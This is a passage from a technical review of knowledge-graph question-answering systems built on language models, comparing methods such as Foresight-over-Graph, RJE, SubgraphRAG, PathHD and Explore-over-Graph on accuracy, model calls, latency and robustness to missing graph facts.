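| WebQSP | Foresight-over-Graph | 2.3 | 2,086 | 90.2 |

Foresight-over-Graph was the most accurate and made the fewest calls on both sets. The usage figures for the two older systems are identical to those Chen and colleagues published in 2024, so they were probably copied rather than measured again. The paper gives Foresight-over-Graph's total on CWQ as 4,585 tokens, but its input and output figures add up to the 3,757 shown here.

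Foresight-over-Graph's headline claim of a 16.58% improvement on CWQ refers to a relative gain, from Plan-on-Graph's 75.0 to its own 87.4. But 87.4 is a "Hit" score, which counts a question as correct if any of the system's answers is right, so a system that lists several answers gets several chances. Chen and colleagues describe Plan-on-Graph's 75.0 as Hits@1. On Hits@1, Foresight-over-Graph scored 78.4, a lead of 3.4 points.

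The comparison also includes one trained system and two untrained ones. The trained system's language model needs no fine-tuning, but its scoring network was trained separately for each question set, on triples from the paths to known answers. For each of these triples, the researchers sampled up to about 20 neighbouring triples as wrong examples, ten around each of its two entities.

The Foresight-over-Graph paper reports no waiting times, so it is unclear how much faster the system is. It describes the extra graph computation as minor compared with the language model's work. On CWQ, the system's output was 295 tokens per question, only 16% less than Plan-on-Graph's 353. At the speed Chen and colleagues observed, generating that output would take about 19 seconds, compared with 23 seconds for a full Plan-on-Graph run. Current models generate text faster, but cutting calls by 79% still need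 not shorten the wait by nearly as much.

The backward flow matters most on hard questions. With GPT-4o, removing it lowered Hits@1 from 80.2 to 68.4 on CWQ, but only from 89.7 to 86.9 on WebQSP. Most WebQSP questions involve one hop, so there is little to look ahead to. Removing the memory instead lowered the CWQ score slightly more, to 67.1.

Foresight-over-Graph can still lose the right path, because once the language model explicitly rejects a triple, the software excludes it for the rest of the search. A triple that scores below 0.7 is only hidden and may return in a later round. The prompt also forbids outside knowledge, so the model could not have supplied Albanese's party from memory as it did in Think-on-Graph. This restriction makes answers easier to trace but leaves the system more exposed to gaps in the graph.

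### RJE: explore only when the evidence falls short

Foresight-over-Graph runs the same process for every question, while *RJE* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), short for retrieval, judgment and exploration, reserves the exploration step for questions that need it. A small trained model first retrieves candidate paths, and another ranks them and keeps the best ten. The language model then judges whether these paths are sufficient and, if so, answers in the same call, so an easy question can take only one call.

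If the evidence is insufficient, the model splits the question into one part for each topic entity and searches much as Think-on-Graph does, starting where the retrieved paths end. For a question about which of Peyton Manning's father's teams has a mascot named Viktor the Viking, the retrieved paths had already reached the father, Archie Manning, so the search continued from him and saved a hop. The trained retriever also shortens each list of relations to 30 before the model reads it. The search can run up to two rounds on WebQSP and four on CWQ, so a hard question may still need many calls.

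Lin and colleagues also ran Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph on the same models, which makes their comparison one of the more useful ones. The table shows Hits@1 on CWQ.

| Model | Think-on-Graph | Plan-on-Graph | RJE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.6 | 21.4 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5 | 43.6 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39.0 | 54.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.4 | 67.2 | 77.1 |

Small models were very poor at steering a search alone. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama, RJE scored almost three times as high as Plan-on-Graph. RJE's retriever and ranker had been trained on the question sets, so they could take over decisions that the small model handled badly. With GPT-4o-mini, RJE led Plan-on-Graph by ten points, and Plan-on-Graph's lead over Think-on-Graph shrank to less than two. Foresight-over-Graph reports 73.5 on CWQ with the same model, which is lower than RJE's score, but no one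 ran the two systems side by side.

Without the later search, RJE's accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter Llama fell from 71.5 to 41.1 on CWQ and from 89.2 to 73.7 on WebQSP. Removing the initial retrieval instead lowered accuracy less, to 60.7 and 83.9. The drop without the search is evidence that extra calls can be worthwhile on hard questions. It doesn't show that every one-call system would do so badly, because RJE deliberately retrieves only a few highly relevant paths and relies on the search to fill the gaps.

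### Training the model to search

Search-on-Graph still has the model direct the search but, like Xiang and Wu, criticizes Think-on-Graph for pruning without regard to the path so far. Shan and Luo's results suggest that ignoring the path matters mainly for weaker models.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to search. The model attempts many questions, and training strengthens the choices that earn a reward. *Search-on-Graph-R1* (2026) and KBQA-R1 both apply this method to searching knowledge graphs. KBQA-R1 trains the model's policy, meaning how it chooses its next action. Most of the trial and error then happens during training, so the model has less need to try alternatives while a user waits.

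KBQA-R1 reportedly answers 155.6 questions a minute, about 26 times as many as the 5.9 answered by a system that uses tree search to explore many possible sequences of actions for each question. At that rate, each answer would take about 0.4 seconds if the server worked on one question at a time, or about 19 seconds if it worked on 50 at once. The comparison therefore shows that a trained policy can greatly reduce the computing needed per question, but each user's wait also depends on how many questions the server handles at once.

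## Single-pass grounding: SubgraphRAG and PathHD

Training a model to search, as KBQA-R1 does, reduces the computation each search needs, but the model still has to direct it. SubgraphRAG and PathHD do the whole search with methods that need less computation than a language model, then call the language model once, at the end. SubgraphRAG uses a small trained network to pick out useful triples. PathHD has no trained retriever and compares relation sequences by arithmetic on long vectors.

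Earlier systems also gathered their evidence in one pass. KAPING, from 2023, takes the triples around the entities in a question, keeps those whose text is most similar to the question, and puts them in the prompt. G-Retriever looks for a small connected subgraph that contains as much relevant material as possible, a task that *Foresight-over-Graph* identifies as a "Prize-Collecting Steiner Tree" problem. KG-GPT splits the question into parts, retrieves evidence for each, and has the model reason over all of it, so it needs more than one model call.

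### Scoring every triple at once

Li, Miao and Li (2025) introduced SubgraphRAG in *Simple Is Effective*. The system scores every triple in the part of the graph around the topic entities by how likely it is to help answer the question, then passes the best 100 to the language model. Those 100 are 2.3% of the candidates on average, which implies that a typical question has a few thousand candidates.

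The scorer is a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. To judge the triple (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese) for the Canberra question, it receives five lists of numbers joined end to end:

- an embedding of the question
- an embedding of "Australia"
- an embedding of "prime minister"
- an embedding of "Anthony Albanese"
- the positions of the two entities relative to Canberra

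A ready-made text model with 434 million parameters produces the embeddings. It can embed every entity and relation before any questions arrive, so a new question requires only one new embedding. A network that read the question and the triple together might rank triples better, but it would have to process each pair from scratch.

SubgraphRAG also scores each triple separately, so one mistake need not cause another. If Think-on-Graph drops Australia, it never reaches Albanese. SubgraphRAG can give the prime-minister triple a high score even if it underrates the triple that links Canberra to Australia.

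### Encoding distance from the topic entity

The words of the Canberra question match the "prime minister" relation of any country, so the scorer also needs to know where each triple lies. Li and colleagues call their solution directional distance encoding. Each topic entity starts with a 1 and every other entity with a 0. In each round, an entity takes the average of the previous numbers of all the entities with arrows pointing to it:

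s(e, round l + 1) = mean of s(e′, round l), over all triples (e′, relation, e)

With only the three example triples about Canberra in the graph, this gives:

| Entity | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Australia | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthony Albanese | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Australian Labor Party | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The column that contains the 1 shows how many arrows separate the entity from Canberra. In a real graph the numbers are usually fractions. If Sydney also had an arrow to Australia, for example, Australia's number in round 1 would be ½.

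The software then repeats the process against the direction of the arrows. This helps with questions that have two topic entities, such as the one about who influenced Arthur Miller and was influenced by Lucian. Shakespeare would get one number from Miller along the arrows and another from Lucian against them. The scorer can use both numbers to place Shakespeare between the two, without the guess that Think-on-Graph requires.

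Information about position clearly helped the scorer on two-hop CWQ questions. With text embeddings alone, it found 69% of the triples on the shortest paths from the topic entity to the answer. Marking the topic entities raised this to 75%, and the full distance encoding raised it to 82%. Li and colleagues also tried a more complex graph neural network, which often did worse than the simple scorer.

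The shortest paths also serve as training data. For each training question, the network learns to give high scores to triples on these paths and low scores to the rest. Reasoning on Graphs (RoG) learns its plans from the same kind of path, so both systems can learn from paths that reach the right answer for the wrong reason.

To find useful evidence beyond the shortest paths, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o select up to 20 relevant triples per question. On WebQSP, RoG retrieved 71% of the shortest-path triples but 39% of those GPT-4o selected, while SubgraphRAG retrieved 88% and 87%, respectively. The labelling prompt describes the triples GPT-4o chose from as "retrieved" but doesn't specify the retriever. If SubgraphRAG's retriever supplied them, the test may have favoured SubgraphRAG.

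### Small and large models with the same evidence

The prompt contains the triples in brackets, the question and worked examples of how to reason from triples to an answer. The list of triples can be repetitive. For a CWQ question about the languages spoken in the country that contains Nord-Ouest Department, the first ten triples connect only three pairs of entities: Haiti with the department, Haiti with French, and Haiti with Haitian Creole. Four of the ten are different ways of stating that the department is in Haiti.

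The evidence can span more than one path, which suits questions with two conditions. When asked which film Angelina Jolie directed and Erwin Stoff produced, the model listed three films by Jolie and twelve by Stoff, then found *Unbroken* on both lists.

These are the main results for different language models. The scores are Hit, which accepts any correct answer in the list.

| Language model | Triples | WebQSP | CWQ |
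|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 86.6 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 86.2 | 57.9 |
| ChatGPT | 100 | 83.1 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 90.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 89.8 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 91.2 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 200 | 90.9 | 67.5 |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama came within about three points of GPT-4o on WebQSP but trailed by almost ten on CWQ. A small model can evidently read the evidence for simple questions, but harder ones still benefit from a stronger model. Its score of 57.0 on CWQ is still respectable for its size. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 35.5 when it steered Think-on-Graph, although they used the stricter Hits@1 metric.

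The best number of triples depends on the model. GPT-4o-mini did better with 500 triples than with 100, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama did much worse with longer lists. A longer list is more likely to include the answer but also more likely to distract the model.

With GPT-4o and 200 triples, SubgraphRAG scored almost as high on CWQ as the 67.6 published for Think-on-Graph with GPT-4. But GPT-4o is a newer model, and SubgraphRAG's scorer had been trained on CWQ questions, so the comparison doesn't show that one call is as good as a search guided by the model. On the other hand, Li and colleagues could not reproduce Think-on-Graph's score with its published code.

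Training the scorer on the same dataset used for testing helped most on CWQ. With GPT-4o-mini, training it on WebQSP instead lowered the CWQ score from 62.0 to 54.2, but passing 500 triples to the model brought the score back to 60.8. Training the scorer on CWQ lowered the WebQSP score only from 90.1 to 88.1, perhaps partly because more than half of the WebQSP test questions, or variants of them, appear in the CWQ training data.

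The overlap also affects RoG, whose published model was trained on both sets together. When Li and colleagues retrained RoG on each set separately, its score fell from 86.7 to 82.2 on WebQSP and from 61.9 to 60.6 on CWQ.

Another experiment kept the prompt and the 8-billion-parameter Llama fixed and changed only the evidence.

| Evidence | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 32.3 |
| Random triples | 60.1 | 35.9 |
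| Random triples, without those containing an answer | 33.5 | 22.7 |
| Triples most similar to the question in wording | 74.1 | 43.6 |
| RoG's retriever, trained on each set separately | 74.4 | 45.2 |
| SubgraphRAG | 86.6 | 57.0 |

Random triples beat having no evidence, but only because some of them contained the answer. Without those triples, the score fell well below that of the model alone. Part of the benefit of retrieval therefore comes from including the right name in the prompt, even without the facts that justify it.

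### How long SubgraphRAG takes

Li and colleagues report that retrieval took 6 seconds for WebQSP and 12 seconds for CWQ on one graphics processor. These times appear to cover the whole test sets, which have 1,628 and 3,531 questions in their version, so each question would take about 4 milliseconds. If so, RoG's 948 and 2,327 seconds come to about 0.6 seconds per question, a plausible time for a language model to write a few plans.

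The times exclude the graph queries that collect the candidate triples, the one-time embedding of the graph and the final model call. They therefore show that scoring is very fast, but not how long a user would wait for an answer with a small or a large model.

Li and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that, for models such as GPT-4, an extra token in the prompt adds about a hundredth as much delay as an extra token in the reply, and a ten-thousandth as much as an extra call. If a triple takes 20 tokens, adding 100 triples to the prompt causes about a fifth as much delay as an extra call, and adding 500 causes about as much as a full call.

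The length of the reply matters more. SubgraphRAG has the model explain its reasoning, and the reply in the prompt's worked example is roughly 200 tokens long. By the same rule, writing that much takes as long as two extra calls. Shortening the reply might therefore save more time than shortening the list of triples, which fits Chen and colleagues' timings for Plan-on-Graph.

### PathHD: comparing relation sequences without a trained retriever

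Liu, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Free Knowledge-Graph Reasoning with LLMs via Hyperdimensional Path Retrieval*, replaced the trained scorer with fixed random vectors. Their system, PathHD, retrieves whole paths instead of separate triples:

1. Software lists relation sequences that the schema allows, up to a maximum length, so the method depends on having a usable schema.
2. It selects one sequence as a plan for the question and turns it into a long vector, called a hypervector.
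3. It finds actual paths in the graph that follow the listed sequences, and turns each path's relations into a hypervector too.
4. It ranks the paths by how similar their vectors are to the plan's and keeps the best three.
5. The language model receives the question and these paths. It returns a short answer, the numbers of the paths that support it and a reason of one or two sentences.

Each relation gets its own hypervector, made of many small random matrices called blocks. The matrices are unitary, so multiplying by them preserves length, and a path's vector doesn't grow or shrink as the path gets longer. Liu and colleagues used 4 × 4 blocks, so a vector of 4,000 numbers has 250 blocks. Accuracy peaked at about 3,000 to 4,000 numbers on WebQSP and GrailQA and about 6,000 on CWQ.

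### Why founded_by then CEO_of differs from the reverse

To encode a path, the software multiplies the matrices of the path's relations in order, block by block. Following "founded_by" and then "CEO_of" from a company leads to the companies its founder now runs, while following "CEO_of" and then "founded_by" from a chief executive leads to the founder of the executive's company. A method that ignores order would encode both sequences identically.

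Matrix multiplication keeps them apart. Suppose each relation has a single 2 × 2 block, A for "founded_by" and B for "CEO_of":

```
A = | 0   1 |        B = | 1   0 |
    | 1   0 |            | 0  -1 |

A × B = | 0  -1 |    B × A = |  0   1 |
        | 1   0 |            | -1   0 |
```

To compare two blocks of real numbers, the software multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds the results and divides by the product of the blocks' lengths. Each block here has length √2. Comparing A × B with itself gives ((−1)² + 1²) ÷ 2 = 1, a perfect match. Comparing it with B × A gives ((−1) × 1 + 1 × (−1)) ÷ 2 = −1, so the two sequences are as different as possible.

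The matrices in this example were chosen to give opposite results. With random matrices, some blocks of the two products are similar and others are not, so the average similarity over hundreds of blocks is close to 0. The same is true of any two different sequences, so the system can separate a matching path from thousands of others.

Liu and colleagues calculate how long the vectors must be, using a simpler kind made only of 1s and −1s. To keep the similarity of all M wrong paths within ε of zero, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have a length of

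d ≥ (2 ÷ ε²) × ln(2M ÷ δ).

For a limit of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives a vector length of about 2,440 numbers with 1,000 wrong paths and about 3,820 with a million, an increase of only 57%.

Order mattered less in practice than the example suggests. The matrix method scored 86.2 on WebQSP and 71.5 on CWQ, while the best method that ignores order scored 85.1 and 70.2. The graph probably rules out many reversed paths, because a company has no "CEO_of" relation to follow.

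Liu and colleagues suggest diagonal matrices, which have zeros everywhere except on the main diagonal, as an efficient way to create the blocks. But this option would also lose the order, because diagonal matrices give the same product in either order. The other option they mention, products of random reflections, avoids this problem. They do not specify which they used in the experiments.

### How the question enters the ranking

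Random vectors encode which relations a path contains and in what order, but not what the relations mean. The vector for "founded_by" is no closer to the one for "established_by" than to the one for "eye_colour". The ranking therefore tests whether a path matches the plan, and the plan must already capture the question's meaning.

Liu and colleagues say that software produces the plan without a language model, but they do not explain how the software chooses a plan from the wording of the question. This is the most important gap in the method, because the plan determines which paths rank highest.

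The published examples don't resolve it. For a question about a film with Taylor Swift in the cast and music by John Debney, the four highest-scoring paths have similarities between 0.243 and 0.257. Under the method as described, a path that follows the plan should score 1 and the others close to 0.

PathHD can also adjust the similarity in a way that does use training questions:

score = similarity + α × ln(1 + N ÷ (1 + n)) − β × λ^length

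N is the number of training questions, and n is the number whose candidate paths include this relation sequence. The middle term gives rare sequences a higher score. On WebQSP, N is 3,098 and Liu and colleagues set α to 0.2. A sequence found for half of the training questions gains about 0.22, while one found for 31 of them gains about 0.92. The difference, 0.70, is most of the gap between a perfect match and an unrelated path. The retriever's vectors are never trained, but this adjustment relies on training questions and on weights tuned for each question set.

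### How much the final call adds

With GPT-4, PathHD scored 86.2 in Hits@1 on WebQSP and 71.5 on CWQ, with median times of 1.92 and 1.94 seconds per question. Among the systems Liu and colleagues list, it had the highest score on WebQSP, but two multi-call systems beat it on CWQ, the better of them with 75.2. Most of the competing scores come from earlier papers. Liu and colleagues put Think-on-Graph at only three to six calls, well below the averages its creators reported.

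The most interesting result comes from removing the language model. When software simply took the highest-ranked path, the system still scored 85.4 and 70.8.

| Final step | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked path, no language model | 85.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3-8B chooses from three paths | 84.8 | 69.8 |
| GPT-3.5 chooses from three paths | 85.6 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4 chooses from three paths | 86.2 | 71.5 |
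| GPT-4 with no graph, chain-of-thought | 73.2 | 55.6 |

GPT-4 added less than a point on either set, or about 13 of the 1,639 questions on WebQSP. The small Llama made the results slightly worse. Rewording the prompt without changing the task lowered the GPT-4 scores to 85.7 and 70.9, so most of the final call's benefit depended on the prompt's wording.

The model call also takes most of the time. Liu and colleagues put the vector and graph operations at 0.3 to 0.8 seconds, which leaves 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for the model. A system that only has to return an entity's name could therefore skip the call and cut the wait by more than half, with almost no loss of accuracy. A user who wants a readable answer with a reason would still need the call.

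The model can be useful when a question has two conditions. One question asked for a film that featured Logan Lerman and was edited by Mary Jo Markey. The highest-ranked path covered only the editor and led to a wrong film. GPT-4 combined it with another of the three paths, which covered the cast, and correctly answered *The Perks of Being a Wallflower*.

This case makes the score of 70.8 on CWQ hard to understand. About 45% of CWQ questions require checking two separate conditions, which a single path cannot do. Even if the ranking got every other question right, it would have to get about a third of these right by luck to reach that score.

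The model played a much larger role in RoG, where the answering call more than doubled F1 on CWQ. In SubgraphRAG, replacing the small Llama with GPT-4o raised the CWQ score by almost ten points with the same evidence. The model's contribution thus depends on how far the retriever has already narrowed the evidence, which is three ranked paths to choose from in PathHD and 100 triples to combine in SubgraphRAG. PathHD's result is weak evidence that models add little in general, especially while the choice of plan remains unexplained.

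Pruning to three paths helped a little. Sending all the retrieved paths to GPT-4 gave scores of 85.8 and 70.7 and took about half a second longer. Results with two, three and five paths were within half a point of each other.

### When the one retrieval misses something

The main objection to single-pass grounding is that the system cannot recover evidence it missed. Xu and colleagues make this objection to one-off retrieval in general, particularly on multi-hop questions. In a related point, Stanic and colleagues credit Think-on-Graph with explicit pruning steps that can be traced and corrected.

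A good retriever can still make misses uncommon by retrieving enough triples. On average, SubgraphRAG's 100 triples contained 94% of the correct answers on WebQSP and 91% on CWQ. These figures appear to cover only questions whose answers were in the part of the graph it searched. The next table shows GPT-4o-mini's scores on CWQ by number of hops.

| | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
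| Share of questions | 28.0% | 65.9% | 6.1% |
| Correct answers among the 100 triples | 94.6% | 91.6% | 74.1% |
| Shortest-path triples among the 100 | 83.1% | 82.0% | 62.6% |
| Questions answered correctly (Hit) | 67.3% | 72.7% | 54.4% |

For one-hop and two-hop questions, the model often failed even though the answer was in the prompt. Retrieving more evidence would not fix many of these errors, although some prompts contained the answer but lacked some of the facts needed to identify it.

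Coverage is much weaker for questions with three or more hops, where about a quarter of the answers were missing. Distance encoding did not fix this. The scorer without positional information found more of the answers to these questions (79%), but fewer of the triples leading to them. A second round of retrieval could help most with these questions, but they make up only 6% of this set.

The coverage figures also leave out questions whose answers were not in the part of Freebase that SubgraphRAG searched. These made up 683 of the 3,531 CWQ test questions (19%) and 4% of the WebQSP test questions. Better scoring could not recover those answers, because they were missing before scoring began.

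SubgraphRAG can decline to answer when it has missed the evidence. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it declined 29% of the CWQ questions whose answers were not available in its evidence, but still tried to answer the other 71%. It also declined 7% of the questions whose answers were available. RoG never declined in either case.

Tests of repeated retrieval somewhat support the objection. In *Retrieving Minimal and Sufficient Reasoning Subgraphs with Graph Foundation Models*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a one-shot retriever for graphs extracted from text and combined it with IRCoT, a method that alternates between reasoning and retrieval. The first column of figures shows the share of relevant documents among the first five retrieved in one shot. The other columns show the share of questions answered with an exact match.

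| Question set | Documents found in one shot | One-shot retrieval | With IRCoT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 59.8 | 34.8 | 42.8 | 8.0 |
| HotpotQA | 90.5 | 55.4 | 60.5 | 5.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 93.8 | 74.3 | 78.8 | 4.5 |

Repeated retrieval helped most when the first attempt had found the fewest documents, but it still helped when the first attempt had found more than 90% of them.

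The gain may be smaller with a stronger model. In *UltRAG* (Georgiev, Naidu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 writes a graph query, a neural network executes it and GPT-5 chooses among the results. The system normally searches only once, though it is not single-pass grounding because the model writes the query. Allowing several rounds raised F1 by about two points, mostly on complex questions, but the researchers used one round in their main experiments because it was simpler and cheaper.

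Searches guided by a language model, such as Think-on-Graph, also lose evidence when they prune the wrong entity. SubgraphRAG can miss less evidence by giving the language model more triples in the same call, if the model can handle the longer list.

PathHD is more vulnerable to missing the right path because it keeps only three. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that at least one of the three must contain a valid chain of reasoning, and note that every system retrieving a fixed number of candidates has this problem. They say their settings give high coverage of the correct paths, but report no figure.

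## What these systems need from the graph: fixed relations, matched entities and complete facts

Keeping more paths would not help PathHD if the graph lacked the right one. A search can fail because of the graph in three ways. For the Canberra question, the graph might use "head of government" where the system uses "prime minister", and the remedy is a vocabulary the system can use. The software might match "Canberra" to the Australian warship of that name, which calls for better name matching. Or the triple that links Australia to Albanese might be missing, in which case the graph needs more facts.

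### Where each system relies on the ontology

Think-on-Graph depends on the ontology less than most, because the ready-made Freebase queries that Sun and colleagues wrote contain no built-in relation names. For Wikidata, they used nine ready-made lookup functions instead. Moving to another graph therefore takes some programming but no training.

Relation names must be descriptive, because the pruning prompt describes each relation by its name alone. Freebase's names are long but mostly readable, such as "sports.sports_team.team_mascot". Wikidata identifies relations by codes such as P31, which stands for "instance of", so the software has to look up the labels first. If a company's database called its relations "REL_07" and "REL_08", the names would give the model no basis for choosing between them.

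Even when relations have readable names, a model often misses the right one if it has too many to choose from. El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, measured how often a model's selection included the right first relation for a WebQSP question. The rate was 80.2% when the candidates were the relations at the topic entity, and 6.2% when they were all the relations in the graph. The edges around an entity rule out many relations before the model chooses.

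MindMap used graphs with far fewer relations. The English graph that Wen and colleagues built has six: "has symptom", "possible disease", "need medical test", "need medication", "can check disease" and "possible cure disease". They cover the diagnoses, drugs and tests that the English questions ask about. The Chinese graph has 12, including "forbid food", because its questions also ask about diet. Neither graph has a relation for doses or side effects, so MindMap can't retrieve those facts from them. MindMap's software can follow edges with any name, so the ontology here limits which questions it can answer more than it limits how the method works.

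PathHD calls the model only once, but it still depends on the graph's schema to list valid sequences of relations. The portion of Freebase that Luo and colleagues used has 7,058 relations, which could form almost 50 million ordered pairs. The schema leaves only the pairs whose types fit. For example, "capital of" can be followed by "prime minister" because the first leads to a country and the second starts from one.

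| System | How it uses the ontology | What a new graph requires |
|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | The model chooses among relation names | New lookup code |
| MindMap | The model turns relation names into sentences | Loading the graph and embedding its entities |
| Reasoning on Graphs | A trained model writes relation names before the search | More training |
| SubgraphRAG | A trained scorer reads embeddings of relation names | New embeddings and probably more training |
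| PathHD | Software lists the sequences that the schema allows | A usable schema and a vector for each relation |

### Why WebQSP favours Freebase

Sun and colleagues tested Think-on-Graph with both public graphs on their samples of 1,000 questions.

| Graph | Think-on-Graph, WebQSP | Think-on-Graph, CWQ | ToG-R, WebQSP | ToG-R, CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase | 76.2 | 58.8 | 75.1 | 59.2 |
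| Wikidata | 68.6 | 54.9 | 66.7 | 51.9 |

Chain-of-thought prompting without a graph scored 62.0 on WebQSP and 37.6 on CWQ. Relative to those baselines, switching to Wikidata removed more than half of the full system's gain from the graph on WebQSP, but less than a fifth on CWQ.

This does not make Wikidata the poorer graph, because the reference answers in both sets are the results of Freebase queries. Freebase therefore contains the facts under the names used in scoring. An answer from a more current graph can even be marked wrong. When Sun and colleagues put the question about the Phillies' stadium to Bing in July 2023, it returned "BayCare Ballpark", the stadium's name by then. Exact matching would mark that wrong because the reference answer is still "Bright House Field".

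Sun and colleagues also blame Wikidata's size, which makes searching and pruning harder. But Wikidata more than doubled ChatGPT's score on T-REx, a question set built from Wikidata's own triples. How well the graph matches the questions seems to matter more than its size.

ToG-R lost more than the full system on both sets. This may be because Wikidata has far fewer relations than Freebase, so each relation covers a wider range of entities and ToG-R's random choice among those entities is riskier.

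### Nodes without names

One problem is specific to Freebase, which uses unnamed nodes to represent facts with several participants. Think-on-Graph shows these nodes to the model as "UnName_Entity". Sun and colleagues attribute them to an incomplete graph, in which some entities lack a "name" relation. That is probably wrong for the node in the Arthur Miller case, which represented a period of Miller's education. Freebase leaves such nodes unnamed by design, so adding more facts would not fix the problem.

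If an actor has 40 television roles, the entity-pruning prompt may contain 40 identical labels. ToG-R avoids the wasted call by choosing at random, but it is no more likely to find the right role.

Unnamed nodes also use up search depth. A person would consider the link between an actor and a series one fact, but following it takes two steps and up to 14 model calls at a width of 3. That leaves only one step in a search with a depth of 3. Software could treat the two relations as a single step, but it would have to use the schema to identify which nodes to skip.

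### Matching the question's words to entities

Every search has to start from the right node, but many experiments leave out the step of finding it. Think-on-Graph's Freebase queries require an entity's internal identifier, not its name. Sun and colleagues use the language model to extract topic entities, but their appendix includes no prompt for this and no method for turning a name into an identifier. El Khatib and Difallah define the task with the topic entity already given.

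MindMap matches every term by comparing embeddings. In *TERAG*, Xiao, Tsang and Bai (2025) first look for a node with exactly the name in the question, and use the three most similar nodes only if there is none. They suspect that recognising entities limits their system more than reasoning does, because replacing the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers with a 235-billion-parameter one made little difference. The evidence is indirect, since they did not report testing a better entity extractor.

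### Guessing what is missing

Matching an entity correctly doesn't help if the graph lacks the next triple. Wang, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting*, list several causes of gaps, including extraction errors, ambiguous names, ontologies with no place for a fact, and events that happen after the graph's last update. Rare entities also tend to have few recorded facts.

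Explore-over-Graph, which El Khatib and Difallah introduced in September 2026, tries to infer facts missing from the graph. Like Plan-on-Graph, it splits the question into parts, explores from the topic entity and checks which parts it can answer. But it also considers relations and entities that the graph does not connect to the current node.

To suggest relations, it looks at other entities of the same type. The score of relation r for an entity of type t is

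score(r) = F(t, r) ÷ Σ F(t, k), summed over every relation k,

where F(t, r) counts how often entities of type t occur with relation r. If countries have 1,000 such occurrences in a small graph and 150 are "prime minister", that relation scores 0.15. The system can therefore suggest it for Australia even if Australia's own prime-minister triple is missing.

Together, the suggestions and the existing relations make about 98 candidates. The model reads them in random groups of up to 30, keeps some from each group, then chooses among those. On the complete graph, this found the right first relation for 80.4% of WebQSP questions, compared with 77.4% for one long prompt. This small gain takes five calls instead of one, because 98 candidates need four groups and the final choice needs another call.

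To suggest entities, the system uses ComplEx, a model that learns a list of numbers for every entity and relation from the triples that remain in the graph. ComplEx can then score how plausible any triple is, even one missing from the graph. For (Australia, prime minister, ?), it ranks the possible entities by score, so the candidates are educated guesses. A small text model may shorten the list before the language model chooses from it.

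### Accuracy as the edges disappear

The researchers tested the design by removing between 20% and 80% of the triples on the paths to the known answers. They also removed every other relation between the same pairs of entities. The table shows Hits@1 with the complete graph and with 40% of the path triples removed.

| System | WebQSP, complete | WebQSP, 40% removed | CWQ, complete | CWQ, 40% removed |
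|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatKBQA, trained to write graph queries | 78.1 | 49.5 | 76.5 | 39.3 |
| Reasoning on Graphs, trained | 88.6 | 78.2 | 66.1 | 54.2 |
| Think-on-Graph, GPT-3.5 | 76.9 | 63.4 | 47.2 | 37.9 |
| Plan-on-Graph, GPT-3.5 | 82.0 | 69.7 | 63.2 | 53.7 |
| Explore-over-Graph, GPT-3.5 | 83.7 | 77.6 | 64.4 | 55.7 |

Methods that rely on exact queries lost the most, with ChatKBQA's CWQ score falling by nearly half. Explore-over-Graph lost half as many points as Plan-on-Graph on WebQSP, but the two had similar losses on CWQ. With 80% removed, Explore-over-Graph scored 72.3 on WebQSP and 48.7 on CWQ.

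In the same paper, GPT-3.5 scored 76.0 and 54.1 without a graph. With 40% of the triples removed, Explore-over-Graph beat those scores by only 1.6 points on each set, and the other untrained systems did worse than the model alone. With 80% removed, Explore-over-Graph did worse too. El Khatib and Difallah describe their results with 40% removed as "well above" the no-graph scores, which is too strong for GPT-3.5. Their WebQSP baseline is also about 14 points higher than Sun and colleagues' score for ChatGPT, and against that lower score even the damaged graph would look useful. They do not explain the difference.

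Missing relations were easier to guess than missing entities. It is much easier, for example, to infer that a country has a prime minister than to infer who it is. With 80% of the triples removed, the model found the right first relation for only 10.5% of WebQSP questions when it saw just the remaining neighbours, but for 77.0% with the suggestions. The correct entity ranked second on average in the complete graph, 15th with 40% of the triples removed and 51st with 80% removed.

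A less severe test on Wikidata removed facts that rules could infer from the rest of the graph. Explore-over-Graph's F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.52, and StructGPT, the best untrained system on the complete graph, fell from 0.81 to 0.40. Two trained systems scored higher on the incomplete graph, Reasoning on Graphs at 0.62 and another at 0.68.

Even with stronger models, it is unclear how well Think-on-Graph copes with missing facts. On CWQ with 40% of the triples removed, El Khatib and Difallah report 74.1 for Think-on-Graph with GPT-5.5 and 74.0 for GPT-5.5 alone. Wang, Wang and Yu report 59.2 for Think-on-Graph with GPT-5.2 under what they describe as the same settings, and 68.6 for their own system, GraSP. In GraSP, a trained network summarises the structure around an entity for a small language model, which selects evidence for a larger one. When the graph has no direct link between Alan Turing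 and Bletchley Park, the network can use indirect clues, such as Turing's membership of Hut 8 and Hut 8's location at Bletchley Park.

### Missing facts also add calls

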